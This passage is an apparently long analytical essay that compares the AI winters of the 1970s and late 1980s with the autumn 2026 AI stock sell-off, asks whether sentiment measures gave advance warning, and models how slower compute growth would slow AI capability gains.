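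This is a good argument against a sudden panic, though Apollo is a large private lender with an interest in the answer. It is a weaker argument about new spending, because an investor who never sells old loans can still refuse to make new ones, and the hyperscalers' plans for 2027 depend on new loans. The building may also last twenty years while the chips inside it become outdated much sooner, and one of the ECB's concerns is loans that outlast the assets behind them.

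Autumn 2026 was the first serious test of the credit link. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It found that hedge funds had amplified some market moves, but that spillovers between markets were limited. Investors' mood about AI shares therefore changed several times without closing the bond market to AI borrowers. But this was one episode lasting only a few months, and López-Salido and colleagues found that the damage from overconfident lending tends to appear about two years after the overconfidence.

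## Whether hype gave warning of the AI winters

Companies, lenders and investors now provide most of the money for AI. Until the 1980s it came mainly from governments, and in the United States mainly from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Pessimism could therefore cause an AI winter in those years only if it influenced the officials who set research budgets.

### The cuts of the 1960s and 1970s

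The earliest cuts hit machine translation. In 1964, after the American government had spent roughly $20 million on the research, the agencies funding it, including the Defense Department and the CIA, asked a committee of seven scientists to assess it. The main finding of the 1966 report by this Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) was that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was in prospect (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). American funding for machine translation then dried up.

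In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, to review the field. His 1973 report was sceptical about most of it and harshest about robotics, and the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

DARPA's cuts were milder. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the military to research with a direct military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's money for the leading AI laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, hardly fell, but the agency demanded more reports and quicker results. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. After spending $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition, it also cancelled a planned five-year continuation.

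Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, doubts that these events amounted to a winter. He reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. The whole society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suggests that the cuts hurt a few favoured laboratories, whose researchers later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Another historian of the field, Nils Nilsson, dated a boom in AI from about 1975.

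### Enthusiasm before those cuts

Early AI researchers made large promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation. That was six years before the ALPAC report and thirteen before Lighthill's, so as a warning it would have been years too early.

Press coverage would have given no warning. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched *The New York Times*' summaries of its articles from 1956 to 1986. Only 40 summaries mentioned AI, and the earliest dates from 1977, so a count of AI articles would have been zero in both 1966 and 1973.

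The press could also exaggerate what researchers believed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A program scoring the tone of press coverage would have recorded extreme optimism that Minsky may never have felt.

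Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of digitised books stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories call a golden age for AI. Mentions then rose steadily throughout the 1970s.

The earliest survey of experts, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey until 2005, so surveys can't show how expert opinion changed before either winter.

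One sceptic was a good guide. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Three years later Pierce became chairman of ALPAC. His doubts came five years before the cuts, but they mattered because he later had the power to act on them. A committee under Pierce also advised against DARPA's speech programme, but DARPA started it anyway.

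### Expert systems and the cuts of the late 1980s

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if this is true, do that". The best-known was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each computer ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in AI at around $1 billion in 1985.

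Governments joined in. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, in 1981. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, to which it committed $1 billion over ten years. One of its goals was a vehicle that could drive itself. The National Research Council gives these figures for American government spending on AI research:

| Year | All federal AI research | Change on the year before | DARPA's basic AI research |
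|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $106 million | – | $22 million |
| 1985 | $157 million | +49% | $34 million |
| 1986 | $252 million | +60% | $41 million |
| 1987 | $257 million | +2% | $44 million |
| 1988 | $274 million | +7% | $36 million |

Growth in federal spending on AI almost stopped in 1987. Spending still rose in 1988, but DARPA cut its basic AI research by 18% that year.

Customers had begun to leave by then. Several companies made expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. This market collapsed in 1987 because Sun and others sold general-purpose workstations that did the same work for less.

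The expert systems themselves disappointed more slowly. They gave unreliable answers to questions slightly outside their rules, and the rules needed constant updating. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, an expense few other companies could afford. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computer research towards high-speed numerical calculation. The DARPA budget that included basic AI work fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

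Japan's government funded the Fifth Generation project for the planned ten years, at a cost of about $400 million, and ended it in 1992 without reaching its original goals. The expert-system companies also collapsed less completely than the word "winter" suggests. Carnegie Group and Inference, two of the best known, survived until other companies bought them in 1998 and 1999.

### Which measures turned first

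Fast and Horvitz compiled the longest series on press attitudes to AI. They collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and paid people to rate over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. The raters judged how optimistic each paragraph was and whether it expressed particular hopes or worries, such as a worry that AI was progressing too slowly.

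AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell as the winter began in 1987 and reached its low in 1995. The series starts only a year before the fall, so it can't show whether coverage had been unusually high. Tone would have been even less useful as a warning. Over the thirty years, the newspaper published two to three optimistic articles about AI for every pessimistic one, and optimistic articles were the majority of the two even during the winter. Worry about slow progress peaked in 1988, after the Lisp machine market had collapsed.

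The boom turned the conferences of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) into trade shows, so the society's finances are another source of evidence. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that expert systems raised attendance for long enough to bring in substantial income. AAAI's 1987 accounts show net income of $1.16 million, and a gross profit of about $975,000 from tutorials and exhibits alone. The society was therefore still making good money from enthusiasm for AI in the year the Lisp machine makers lost their market, though one year's accounts can't show whether its income had already started to fall.

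Senator counted conference papers with the word "expert" in their titles. The table compares these counts with the other series and treats 1987–88 as the start of the cuts.

| Measure | High point | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert" in titles at AAAI's main conference | 1982 (9 papers) | About five years before |
| AI's share of *New York Times* articles | 1986 or 1987 | Just before or with the cuts |
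| Mentions of "expert systems" in books | Late 1980s | With the cuts |
| Worry about slow progress in *The New York Times* | 1988 | With the cuts |
| "Expert" in titles at AAAI's conference on applications | 1991 (8 of 21 papers) | About three years after |

The titles at the main conference are weak evidence of an early warning. The count fell from nine in 1982 to six in 1983 and two in 1984, but these numbers are tiny and partly reflect how researchers chose to describe their work. Only four of the 23 papers that described applications in 1982 used the word "expert". Someone who had acted on the decline in 1984 would also have missed a boom in which federal AI funding more than doubled.

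Counts of companies are too rough to date a peak. Peter Hart, who started an expert-system company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week, and a standard textbook puts the number of AI companies in the hundreds by 1988.

### The 1984 panel

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a discussion among researchers at AAAI's August 1984 conference in Austin about whether the boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case for the next five years, the self-driving vehicles failed, Japan's government gave up on computing, every start-up collapsed, big companies lost interest, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter".

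The warning came about three years before the Lisp machine market collapsed and 40 months before DARPA abandoned the vehicle. The 40-month gap is almost the same as the 39 months between Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech and the Nasdaq's peak. Readers who saw only the printed transcript, in September 1985, had 27 months' notice before DARPA abandoned the vehicle.

McDermott named events and a time window, which most warnings don't. But he said he didn't think the scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely. His list was only partly right. The vehicle failed and many start-ups closed, but Japan's project ran its full term, and the American government was still spending more each year when the cuts began.

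Most of the panel expected something milder. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon professor who built XCON, thought disappointed customers would simply become better informed. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk". Ron Ohlander of DARPA made the most accurate forecast, predicting that a shake-out would soon hit makers of AI machines and expert-system companies. He was also confident that government funding would continue, and it did for several years.

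The panel was uneasy partly because its older researchers had seen earlier promises fail. But panel members also knew specific things that a measure of public mood would have missed. Chandrasekaran said that customers wrongly believed they could solve hard problems by adding more rules and faster machines. Roger Schank of Yale said that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had hardly any training. He expected these groups to disappoint, and company presidents to complain to senior defence officials. He thought the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant", because what mattered was the opinion of big business.

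People who knew this still couldn't tell when the cuts would come. Expert systems had much the same weaknesses in 1984 as in 1987. Schank told one businessman in the audience that he wished he could check in two years how the man's AI group had done. In 1986 federal AI funding was growing by 60% a year.

It is also hard to know in advance whose mood to measure. Around 1960, leading AI researchers such as Simon and Minsky were optimistic, while Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was doubtful. By 1984, many experienced researchers were worried, while newcomers were enthusiastic. An analyst who had learned from the 1960s to distrust specialists would have ignored the experienced researchers' worries.

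### Overpromising and the other explanations

Senator blames the winter of the late 1980s on researchers who let excitement override a careful assessment of the technology. This fits the expert-system business well, because customers expected the tools they bought to replace specialists but then had to hire specialists to maintain them.

But large promises don't always end in a bust. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, moved from laboratories to start-ups at about the same time, and won their inventors the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. A hype measure could have been high for both. They differed in whether ordinary companies could use the product without a large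 specialist staff.

Promises were also essential to AI funding in both early booms, according to Technology's Stories, though researchers rarely kept them. A forecaster who saw only the promises would have had as much reason to expect funding to rise as to fall.

The other explanations account for much of the timing:

- **Government reviews.** ALPAC and Lighthill gave officials a reason to cut, and their appointment was public or semi-public evidence that officials had doubts. ALPAC started work two years before its report. But reviews can also follow a decision. Haigh writes that the research council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.
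- **Cheaper computers.** Sun's workstations would have undercut the Lisp machines even if expert systems had worked perfectly. The companies that sold expert-system software could move it to ordinary computers, and the Lisp machine makers couldn't do the same with their hardware.
- **Defence priorities.** In 1981 a panel advising the Pentagon ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s, as War on the Rocks reports. Its officials were therefore enthusiastic only a few years before DARPA turned to high-speed calculation. Budget cuts under President Reagan also played a part.

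Overpromising doesn't easily explain why DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s ended. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the target of recognising 1,000 words of continuous speech and may have exceeded it. DARPA and the researchers hadn't agreed in advance how to test the systems, so they argued about whether the programme had succeeded. Ohlander told the 1984 panel that he thought DARPA had given up the programme in favour of newer projects.

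Overpromising therefore explains the failure of the expert-system companies better than it explains the cuts of the 1970s, and it doesn't explain when either happened. Even if hype had clearly preceded both winters, a 95% confidence interval based on two cases out of two would include rates as low as 16% for how often hype leads to a winter. Historians also study these two booms because they ended badly, and Haigh's figures suggest that one of the winters may hardly count. The late-1980s winter wasn't worldwide, since AI funding and publications kept rising in South Korea. Commentators who have predicted another winter since 2018 have very little history to rely on.

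### Whether AI progress slowed

AI progress didn't necessarily slow when funding and interest fell. Speech recognition allows a rough check, because researchers reported how many words their systems could recognise in continuous speech. HARPY, which was built under a DARPA programme, recognised about 1,000 words in 1976. Dragon Systems, whose founders had worked on the same programme, demonstrated a 5,000-word system on a personal computer in 1990 and sold a 23,000-word product in 1997. Vocabulary grew by about 12% a year up to 1990 and 24% a year during the winter that followed. The systems also differed in speed and in the kinds of sentences they could handle, and faster computers explain part of the gain.

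The slower period includes 1976 to 1984, when DARPA had no large speech programme. The cut may have delayed progress, though IBM kept working on speech throughout. Chess programs improved during both winters. One reached master strength in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

Machine translation is the most likely case of a real slowdown, because its American funding almost disappeared and the next major advance, IBM's statistical method, came only around 1990. But ALPAC had recommended caution because progress was already poor, so the slowdown probably came first and caused the funding cut. This is the reverse of the sequence in which worsening sentiment reduces funding and reduced funding slows progress.

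A measure based on the term "artificial intelligence" would also have missed some of the most important work. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, lost most of their funding around 1970, and interest in them revived in the 1980s. Textbooks of the time defined AI as reasoning with rules and symbols, so researchers pursued neural networks under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". This work continued through the 1990s, while mentions of AI in books fell steeply.

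## How the measures did before the AI sell-off of autumn 2026

Few dated measurements of mood survive from before the AI winters. But in the year before AI shares fell in autumn 2026, fund managers, researchers and journalists published judgements of the boom almost every month, so we can check which judgements came before the fall and which came only after it.

### How far prices fell

Chip makers' shares peaked first. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 chip companies, more than doubled between the end of 2025 and 22 June 2026, when it closed at a record 14,634.72. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, reports that the index then lost 20.6% in July. It had recovered some of that loss by 6 October, when the Nasdaq Composite reached a record. KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year* reports that the Composite was then up as much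 as 18.7% for the year.

Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* traces the sell-off to early October, when three companies delayed or withdrew plans to list their shares: the AI-chip rental company Firmus Grid, the data-centre operator AirTrunk, and SB Energy, a data-centre and power company backed by SoftBank. In this account, investors first moved into chip makers and then into Amazon and Alphabet, which looked safer, before selling those too. Chip makers can't have protected investors for long, because EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026) reports that the index fell on each of the eight trading days after 6 October.

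| Date in 2026 | Chip index at the close | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,634.72 | – |
| 6 October | 13,217.82 | 10% |
| 16 October | 11,137.29 | 24% |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | 27% |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | 31% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | 43% |
| 30 November | 9,438.71 | 36% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | 36% |

On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28% to 22,617.73, 18% below its record and more than 2% below where it started the year.

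The Nasdaq 100 came closest to a bear market, usually defined as a 20% fall. It crossed that line on 20 November but recovered just before the close, according to Lange's *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025* (2026), though some reports that day counted it as a bear market. On 25 November it was again 20% below its record during the day, but it closed at 26,046.9, down 0.6% on the day, according to 中财网's *美国股市：逢低买盘助美股收窄跌幅 纳斯达克100指数短暂进入熊市* (2026), a Chinese market report. The close was about 17% below the record.

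Prices then rose for a week and fell again. On 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37% and closed at 24,186.78 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). That left it about 12% below its record and 4% up for the year. The chip index, which had closed above 10,000 the day before, fell 6.4%.

### Whether this was a crash

Chip shares had clearly met Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a run-up. Masoni (2026), in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, reported on 17 July that the chip index had more than doubled in a year, even after falling nearly 18% from its June peak. At the peak it must have been at least 2.4 times its July 2025 level. The average large American company's shares had risen 11%.

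On 20 November the chip index closed 42.5% below its June record. A 40% fall, to 8,781, counts as a crash, so chip shares have crashed by daily closing prices. But Greenwood and colleagues use monthly data, and at the end of November the index was 35.5% below its record. By their method it hasn't crashed yet, though a crash by some time in 2028 would still count. The fall also doesn't meet the stricter test of Goetzmann and colleagues, who require prices to halve after doubling. Even at its low, the index was 19% above its level at the end of 2025.

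The wider market has not come near a crash on either definition. Nvidia's shares fell more than 40% between 6 October and 20 November, but Nvidia is a single company, and its shares rose 31% on the next trading day.

About half of past run-ups of this size ended in a crash, so someone who knew only that chip shares had doubled would have put the odds of a crash at roughly even. To be useful, a sentiment measure would have had to predict better than that.

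### Warnings in autumn 2025

Goldfarb and Kirsch's scorecard produced the most pessimistic reading. In October 2025 the journalist Brian Merchant applied it to AI in *WIRED* and arrived at a score of 8 out of 8.

Other readings that autumn were more mixed. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey, a net 20% of fund managers thought companies were investing too much. When the Federal Reserve asked its contacts in banks, funds and universities about risks over the next 12 to 18 months, about 30% mentioned a turn in sentiment towards AI. One of the five gauges on Azhar's dashboard was red, which by his rule meant a boom. Nolan noted that two more were amber and that both green ones were getting worse.

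An investor who had acted on the warnings would have sold far too early. The chip index doubled in the first half of 2026. Someone who sold a Nasdaq Composite fund at the end of 2025 could have bought it back about 2% cheaper on 20 November 2026, but would have paid about 4% more on 4 December. Chip shares have not fallen below their end-of-2025 price since.

The *WIRED* score was a false alarm on a twelve-month window but a correct warning on a two-year one, because chip shares first closed 40% below their record nearly thirteen months after the article. The scorecard doesn't specify a window, so either verdict is defensible. The Federal Reserve's question did specify one, and the fall came within it. But most of the contacts didn't mention AI, and more of them worried about government policy than about AI.

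Azhar's dashboard correctly indicated a boom if it is judged by whether prices kept rising over the next few months. But none of its gauges was red in early 2026, and three would have had to turn red by June to warn chip investors.

### Readings in 2026

Fund managers worried least about an AI bubble shortly before chip shares peaked:

| Bank of America survey | Named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk |
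|---|---|
| November 2025 | 45% |
| May 2026 | 11% |
| October 2026 | 23% |
| November 2026 | 34% |

This fits Powell's view that quiet is more dangerous than open worry. So does the drop in searches for "AI bubble" by mid-January, five months before the chip peak.

This pattern calls for caution because managers can name only one risk and because it comes from a single boom. Inflation worried managers more in May, and in September and October they most often named a disorderly rise in bond yields, which 31–33% chose, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). An investor who had treated the quiet of mid-January as a warning would have missed most of the rise in chip shares.

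Fund flows gave a warning closer to the peak than investors' opinions did. Masoni reports that funds specialising in chip shares took in a record net $10 billion from January to the end of May. Chip shares peaked three weeks later. But money tends to follow past returns, so inflows to a booming sector often set records, and anyone using them as a warning would need a way to tell which record matters.

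In the July survey, 82% of fund managers called chip shares the most crowded trade, meaning the bet that the most investors had already made, and none reported betting against the sector. The index had already peaked, but it fell by roughly another 30% from mid-July to its low on 20 November. The survey result is a weaker warning than it looks, because fund managers had also named the Magnificent Seven the most crowded trade every month for two years up to March 2025, while those shares mostly rose.

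Masoni also cites figures from Torsten Slok of Apollo on demand for big technology companies' bonds. In February investors ordered nearly five times the amount on offer, and in July less than twice. The drop came three months before the Nasdaq's peak, which fits the earlier evidence that lenders' mood is a better guide than shareholders'. But the ratio of orders to bonds on offer also falls when companies sell more bonds, even if demand stays the same. Orders of $100 billion are five times an offer of $20 billion but only twice an offer of $50 billion.

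The most useful warning that July may have come from comparing analysts' forecasts, without any measure of sentiment. The research firm Empirical Research pointed out that analysts expected hyperscalers' capex to grow more slowly, yet expected the chip makers that depend on it to keep growing very fast. Both forecasts could be right only if the chip makers found other customers. Dionysius Lardner had used the same sort of reasoning about British railways in 1846.

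By August, 71% of fund managers expected no cut in spending. In October, as the Nasdaq peaked, 30% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, and a net 37% were still overweight technology shares relative to their benchmarks.

### The November survey

Bank of America ran its next survey from 6 to 12 November. The net share of respondents overweight in technology stocks had dropped to 12%, 38% thought companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52% now expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. Michael Hartnett, the bank's strategist, said the euphoria was over.

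The technology figure seems to have been neither a record low nor a record cut, though reports have called it one or the other. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) describes the 25-point drop as the steepest in a month since June 2006. At 12%, managers who were overweight in technology still outnumbered those who were underweight, while the reverse was true in 2022.

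These answers came after the fall had begun. Chip shares fell 12.25% on 5 November, the day before the survey opened. When the results came out on 17 November, the Nasdaq Composite was at 24,328.38 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026), about 12% below its record. It dropped another 7% in the next three days, but on 4 December it was within 1% of its 17 November level, so an investor who sold on the news had gained almost nothing.

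Other answers in the same survey looked optimistic. Managers cut their average cash holdings from 3.9% to 3.6%, and a net 41% still held more shares than usual, down only three points from October. They had apparently moved out of technology and into other shares. The bank's cash rule gave a sell signal in October, but it had also given one in December 2025, ten months before the peak.

General measures of mood did no better. The VIX, which measures expected volatility, was at 19.3 on 13 November, when chip shares had lost 23% since 6 October. It did not reach 38.5 until the following week. The Conference Board's index of American consumer confidence rose during the sell-off, from 91.9 in October to 103.3 in November, its highest since January 2025.

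### Lead times compared

The table compares the main readings with the two peaks. It includes the press index of Grotteria and colleagues, which estimates the probability that a bubble exists.

| Reading | Date | Before the chip peak (22 June) | Before the Nasdaq peak (6 October) | Pointed to a fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard in *WIRED*: 8 out of 8 | October 2025 | 8 months | 11 months | Yes |
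| Net 20% of fund managers see overinvestment | November 2025 | 7 months | 11 months | Yes |
| About 30% of Federal Reserve contacts cite AI sentiment | Autumn 2025 | 7–8 months | 11 months | Weakly |
| One of Azhar's five gauges red | November 2025 | 7 months | 11 months | No |
| Few searches for "AI bubble" | January 2026 | 5 months | 9 months | Only if quiet is a bad sign |
| 11% name an AI bubble as top risk | May 2026 | 1 month | 5 months | Only if quiet is a bad sign |
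| Record inflows to chip funds | To end of May 2026 | 3 weeks | 4 months | Yes |
| Bond orders down from 5 to 2 times the offer | July 2026 | After | 3 months | Yes |
| 82% call chips the most crowded trade | July 2026 | After | 3 months | Yes |
| 71% expect no spending cut | August 2026 | After | 2 months | No |
| Press index at 97% | September 2026 | After | 1 month or less | Yes |
| 30% expect a spending cut | October 2026 | After | Same time | No |
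| 52% expect a spending cut | November 2026 | After | After | Moved after prices |

Of the seven readings marked "yes" or "weakly", three came eleven months before the Nasdaq's peak and four within about four months of it. Those four are easy to pick out now that the peaks are known, but in July an investor would have had to choose between fund managers who thought chips were a crowded trade and, a few weeks later, fund managers who expected no cut.

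The press index appears to have the best timing of the measures, but this is weak evidence unless we know how long the index had been so high.

### Other things that happened that autumn

Even a well-timed warning wouldn't show that excess enthusiasm caused the fall, because several other things could have done so.

**Interest rates.** The yield on ten-year American government bonds closed at 5.05% on 19 November, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise rates in December. Higher rates reduce the value of fast-growing companies most. If investors raise the return they demand from 8% to 8.5%, a company that will pay out $10 billion next year loses 11% of its value if its payments grow 4% a year (from $250 billion to $222 billion) and 20% if they grow 6% (from $500 billion to $400 billion).

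That could explain why AI shares fell more than others, but it can't explain the worst day, 20 November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reports that the yield dropped as low as 4.91% that day because investors leaving shares were buying government bonds. If rates were part of the cause, the fund managers who in October named bond yields as the biggest risk anticipated the sell-off better than those who named an AI bubble.

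Several candidates who opposed new data centres won in the midterm elections on 3 November, and chip shares had their worst day of the autumn two days later. But just over half of the chip index's fall between 6 October and 20 November came before the vote. Investors may have anticipated the result, though that seems unlikely to explain half the fall.

**Company results.** Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October after weak results. Intel's were down 28% the following morning, as EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026) reports. Amazon's results added to worries about cash because its AI spending, like Alphabet's and Meta's, now exceeded the cash coming in.

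**Nvidia.** Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November, and the company's shares fell for seven trading days in a row. There were also reports that the American securities regulator was examining its accounts. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the shares rose 31.48% that day. 财联社's *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售，纳指重挫5%，英伟达狂泻14%* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss over the previous seven weeks at 46%. The rise recovered a little over a third of that loss, since a share that falls from 100 to 54 and then rises 31.48% reaches 71. The shares lost some of that gain the next day.

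Nvidia accounted for about 23% of the Nasdaq 100's decline up to 25 November, according to Bloomberg figures reported in 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026). Even if Huang's resignation explained all of Nvidia's fall, more than three-quarters of the index's decline would need another cause.

No survey of AI enthusiasm could have predicted Huang's resignation. Chip shares had been falling for a month when he resigned, and already nervous investors may have reacted more strongly than they would have in June.

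Many investors said at the time that only sentiment had changed. Maximilian Bong-Maurer, a strategist at Allianz, called the fall "sentiment-driven" in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor that nothing fundamental had changed and that expectations had been too high. Nvidia's results support this view. Its revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

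News since then points the other way. On 3 and 4 December investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. AI shares fell over almost exactly the same two months. Some of the sellers in October may have noticed weakening demand before it was public, in which case the fall was partly a response to information and not just a change of mood. Conger himself mentions one such clue, a considerable drop since June in the prices AI companies charge for their models' output.

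The evidence on demand is still mixed. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's public pension fund, points out that the cost of renting even old AI chips has been rising, which suggests there isn't a glut.

### Spending has not followed prices down

Before the sell-off, forecasters already expected spending growth to slow. In July, UBS estimated that hyperscalers' capex would rise 76% in 2026 to $673 billion, 25% in 2027 to about $840 billion, and 6% in 2028.

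In the third quarter of 2026 the four main hyperscalers were already spending at an annual rate of $840 billion. If UBS was counting the same companies, its July forecast would mean no growth in 2027 from that pace.

Other forecasts are much higher. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. It raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. S&P forecasts $1.3 trillion in 2027 for the six largest American cloud companies. These totals cover different sets of companies, so differences in optimism don't fully explain the gap between them and UBS's forecast.

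The best evidence from after the fall comes from suppliers, who know what their customers have ordered. On 17 November, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, up 12% from the last. On 1 December, Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centres, forecast a 24% rise in quarterly revenue, from $3.16 billion to $3.9 billion (both forecasts from EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). Each forecast covers only one quarter, and customers placed many of the orders behind them before October.

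As of 6 December, no hyperscaler is known to have cut its plans because of the sell-off. Microsoft made a small reduction in late October because suppliers were late, and Alphabet left its plan unchanged. The hyperscalers normally revise their plans when they report results, and the next reports are due in late January, so none has had its usual occasion to announce a cut.

Even without that, two months would be too short a test, because British railway companies in the 1840s and American telecom companies in 2000 kept spending heavily for much longer after share prices peaked.

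Smaller companies are finding it harder to raise money. Institutional Investor reports that investors have largely stopped buying new listings of companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave's shares closed at $39.46 on 20 November, below their March 2025 offering price of $40. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that Nvidia, which has invested in its customers and backed their loans, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about doing so. If Nvidia keeps to that, some data-centre companies will lose a guarantor just as they lose access to the stock market.

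The fund managers' expectation of a cut is one of the few recent readings that can be checked against events. The six months covered by the November survey end in mid-May 2027, after two more rounds of results. The question sets no minimum size for a cut. If another hyperscaler trims $5 billion from a $200 billion plan because its transformers arrive late, the 52% who expected a cut will be right even though spending will hardly have changed.

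## How a funding bust would slow AI capabilities

If hyperscalers cut their spending plans, AI developers will have less compute than they expected. How much that slows AI progress depends on how much progress comes from compute, and on whether researchers can keep finding better methods with fewer chips.

### Compute times algorithms

Developers make AI systems more capable by training them with more compute and by improving the algorithms and the training data. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so researchers often combine the two in one figure:

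effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

If a developer trains with 5 times as much compute as last year, and its algorithms are 3 times as efficient, effective compute is 15 times larger. Because the yearly rates multiply, their logarithms add:

log 15 = log 5 + log 3

A logarithmic scale is the useful one for compute because capability scores have risen fairly steadily while compute has grown exponentially. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* that the best score on its index of benchmark results has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

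Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six times. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs grew about 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 1.49-fold (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2).

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that roughly agree, at 2.8×, 3× and 4× a year. The highest is a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for 10× or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× to 60×, but for matching a capability level that another developer has already reached, which is probably easier than exceeding it.

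With compute growing 5 times a year and algorithms 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times. If growth in compute halves to 2.5 times, the product is 7.5, and progress on the log scale is 26% slower:

1 − (log 7.5 ÷ log 15) = 0.26

That cut in compute growth would slow gains on Epoch AI's index from 14 points a year to about 10. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same cut would slow progress by only 18%.

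### Whether better algorithms need more compute

That calculation assumes researchers would find improvements just as quickly with fewer chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume they wouldn't, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model:

1. Capability depends on effective compute. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.
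2. More compute for experiments speeds up the search for better algorithms, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.
3. Algorithms can therefore keep improving at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing.

In the long run, on the log scale, this gives:

growth of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experiment compute

λ is how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. One estimate of λ ÷ β for OpenAI is about 0.95, so its algorithms would improve almost as fast as its experiment compute grows.

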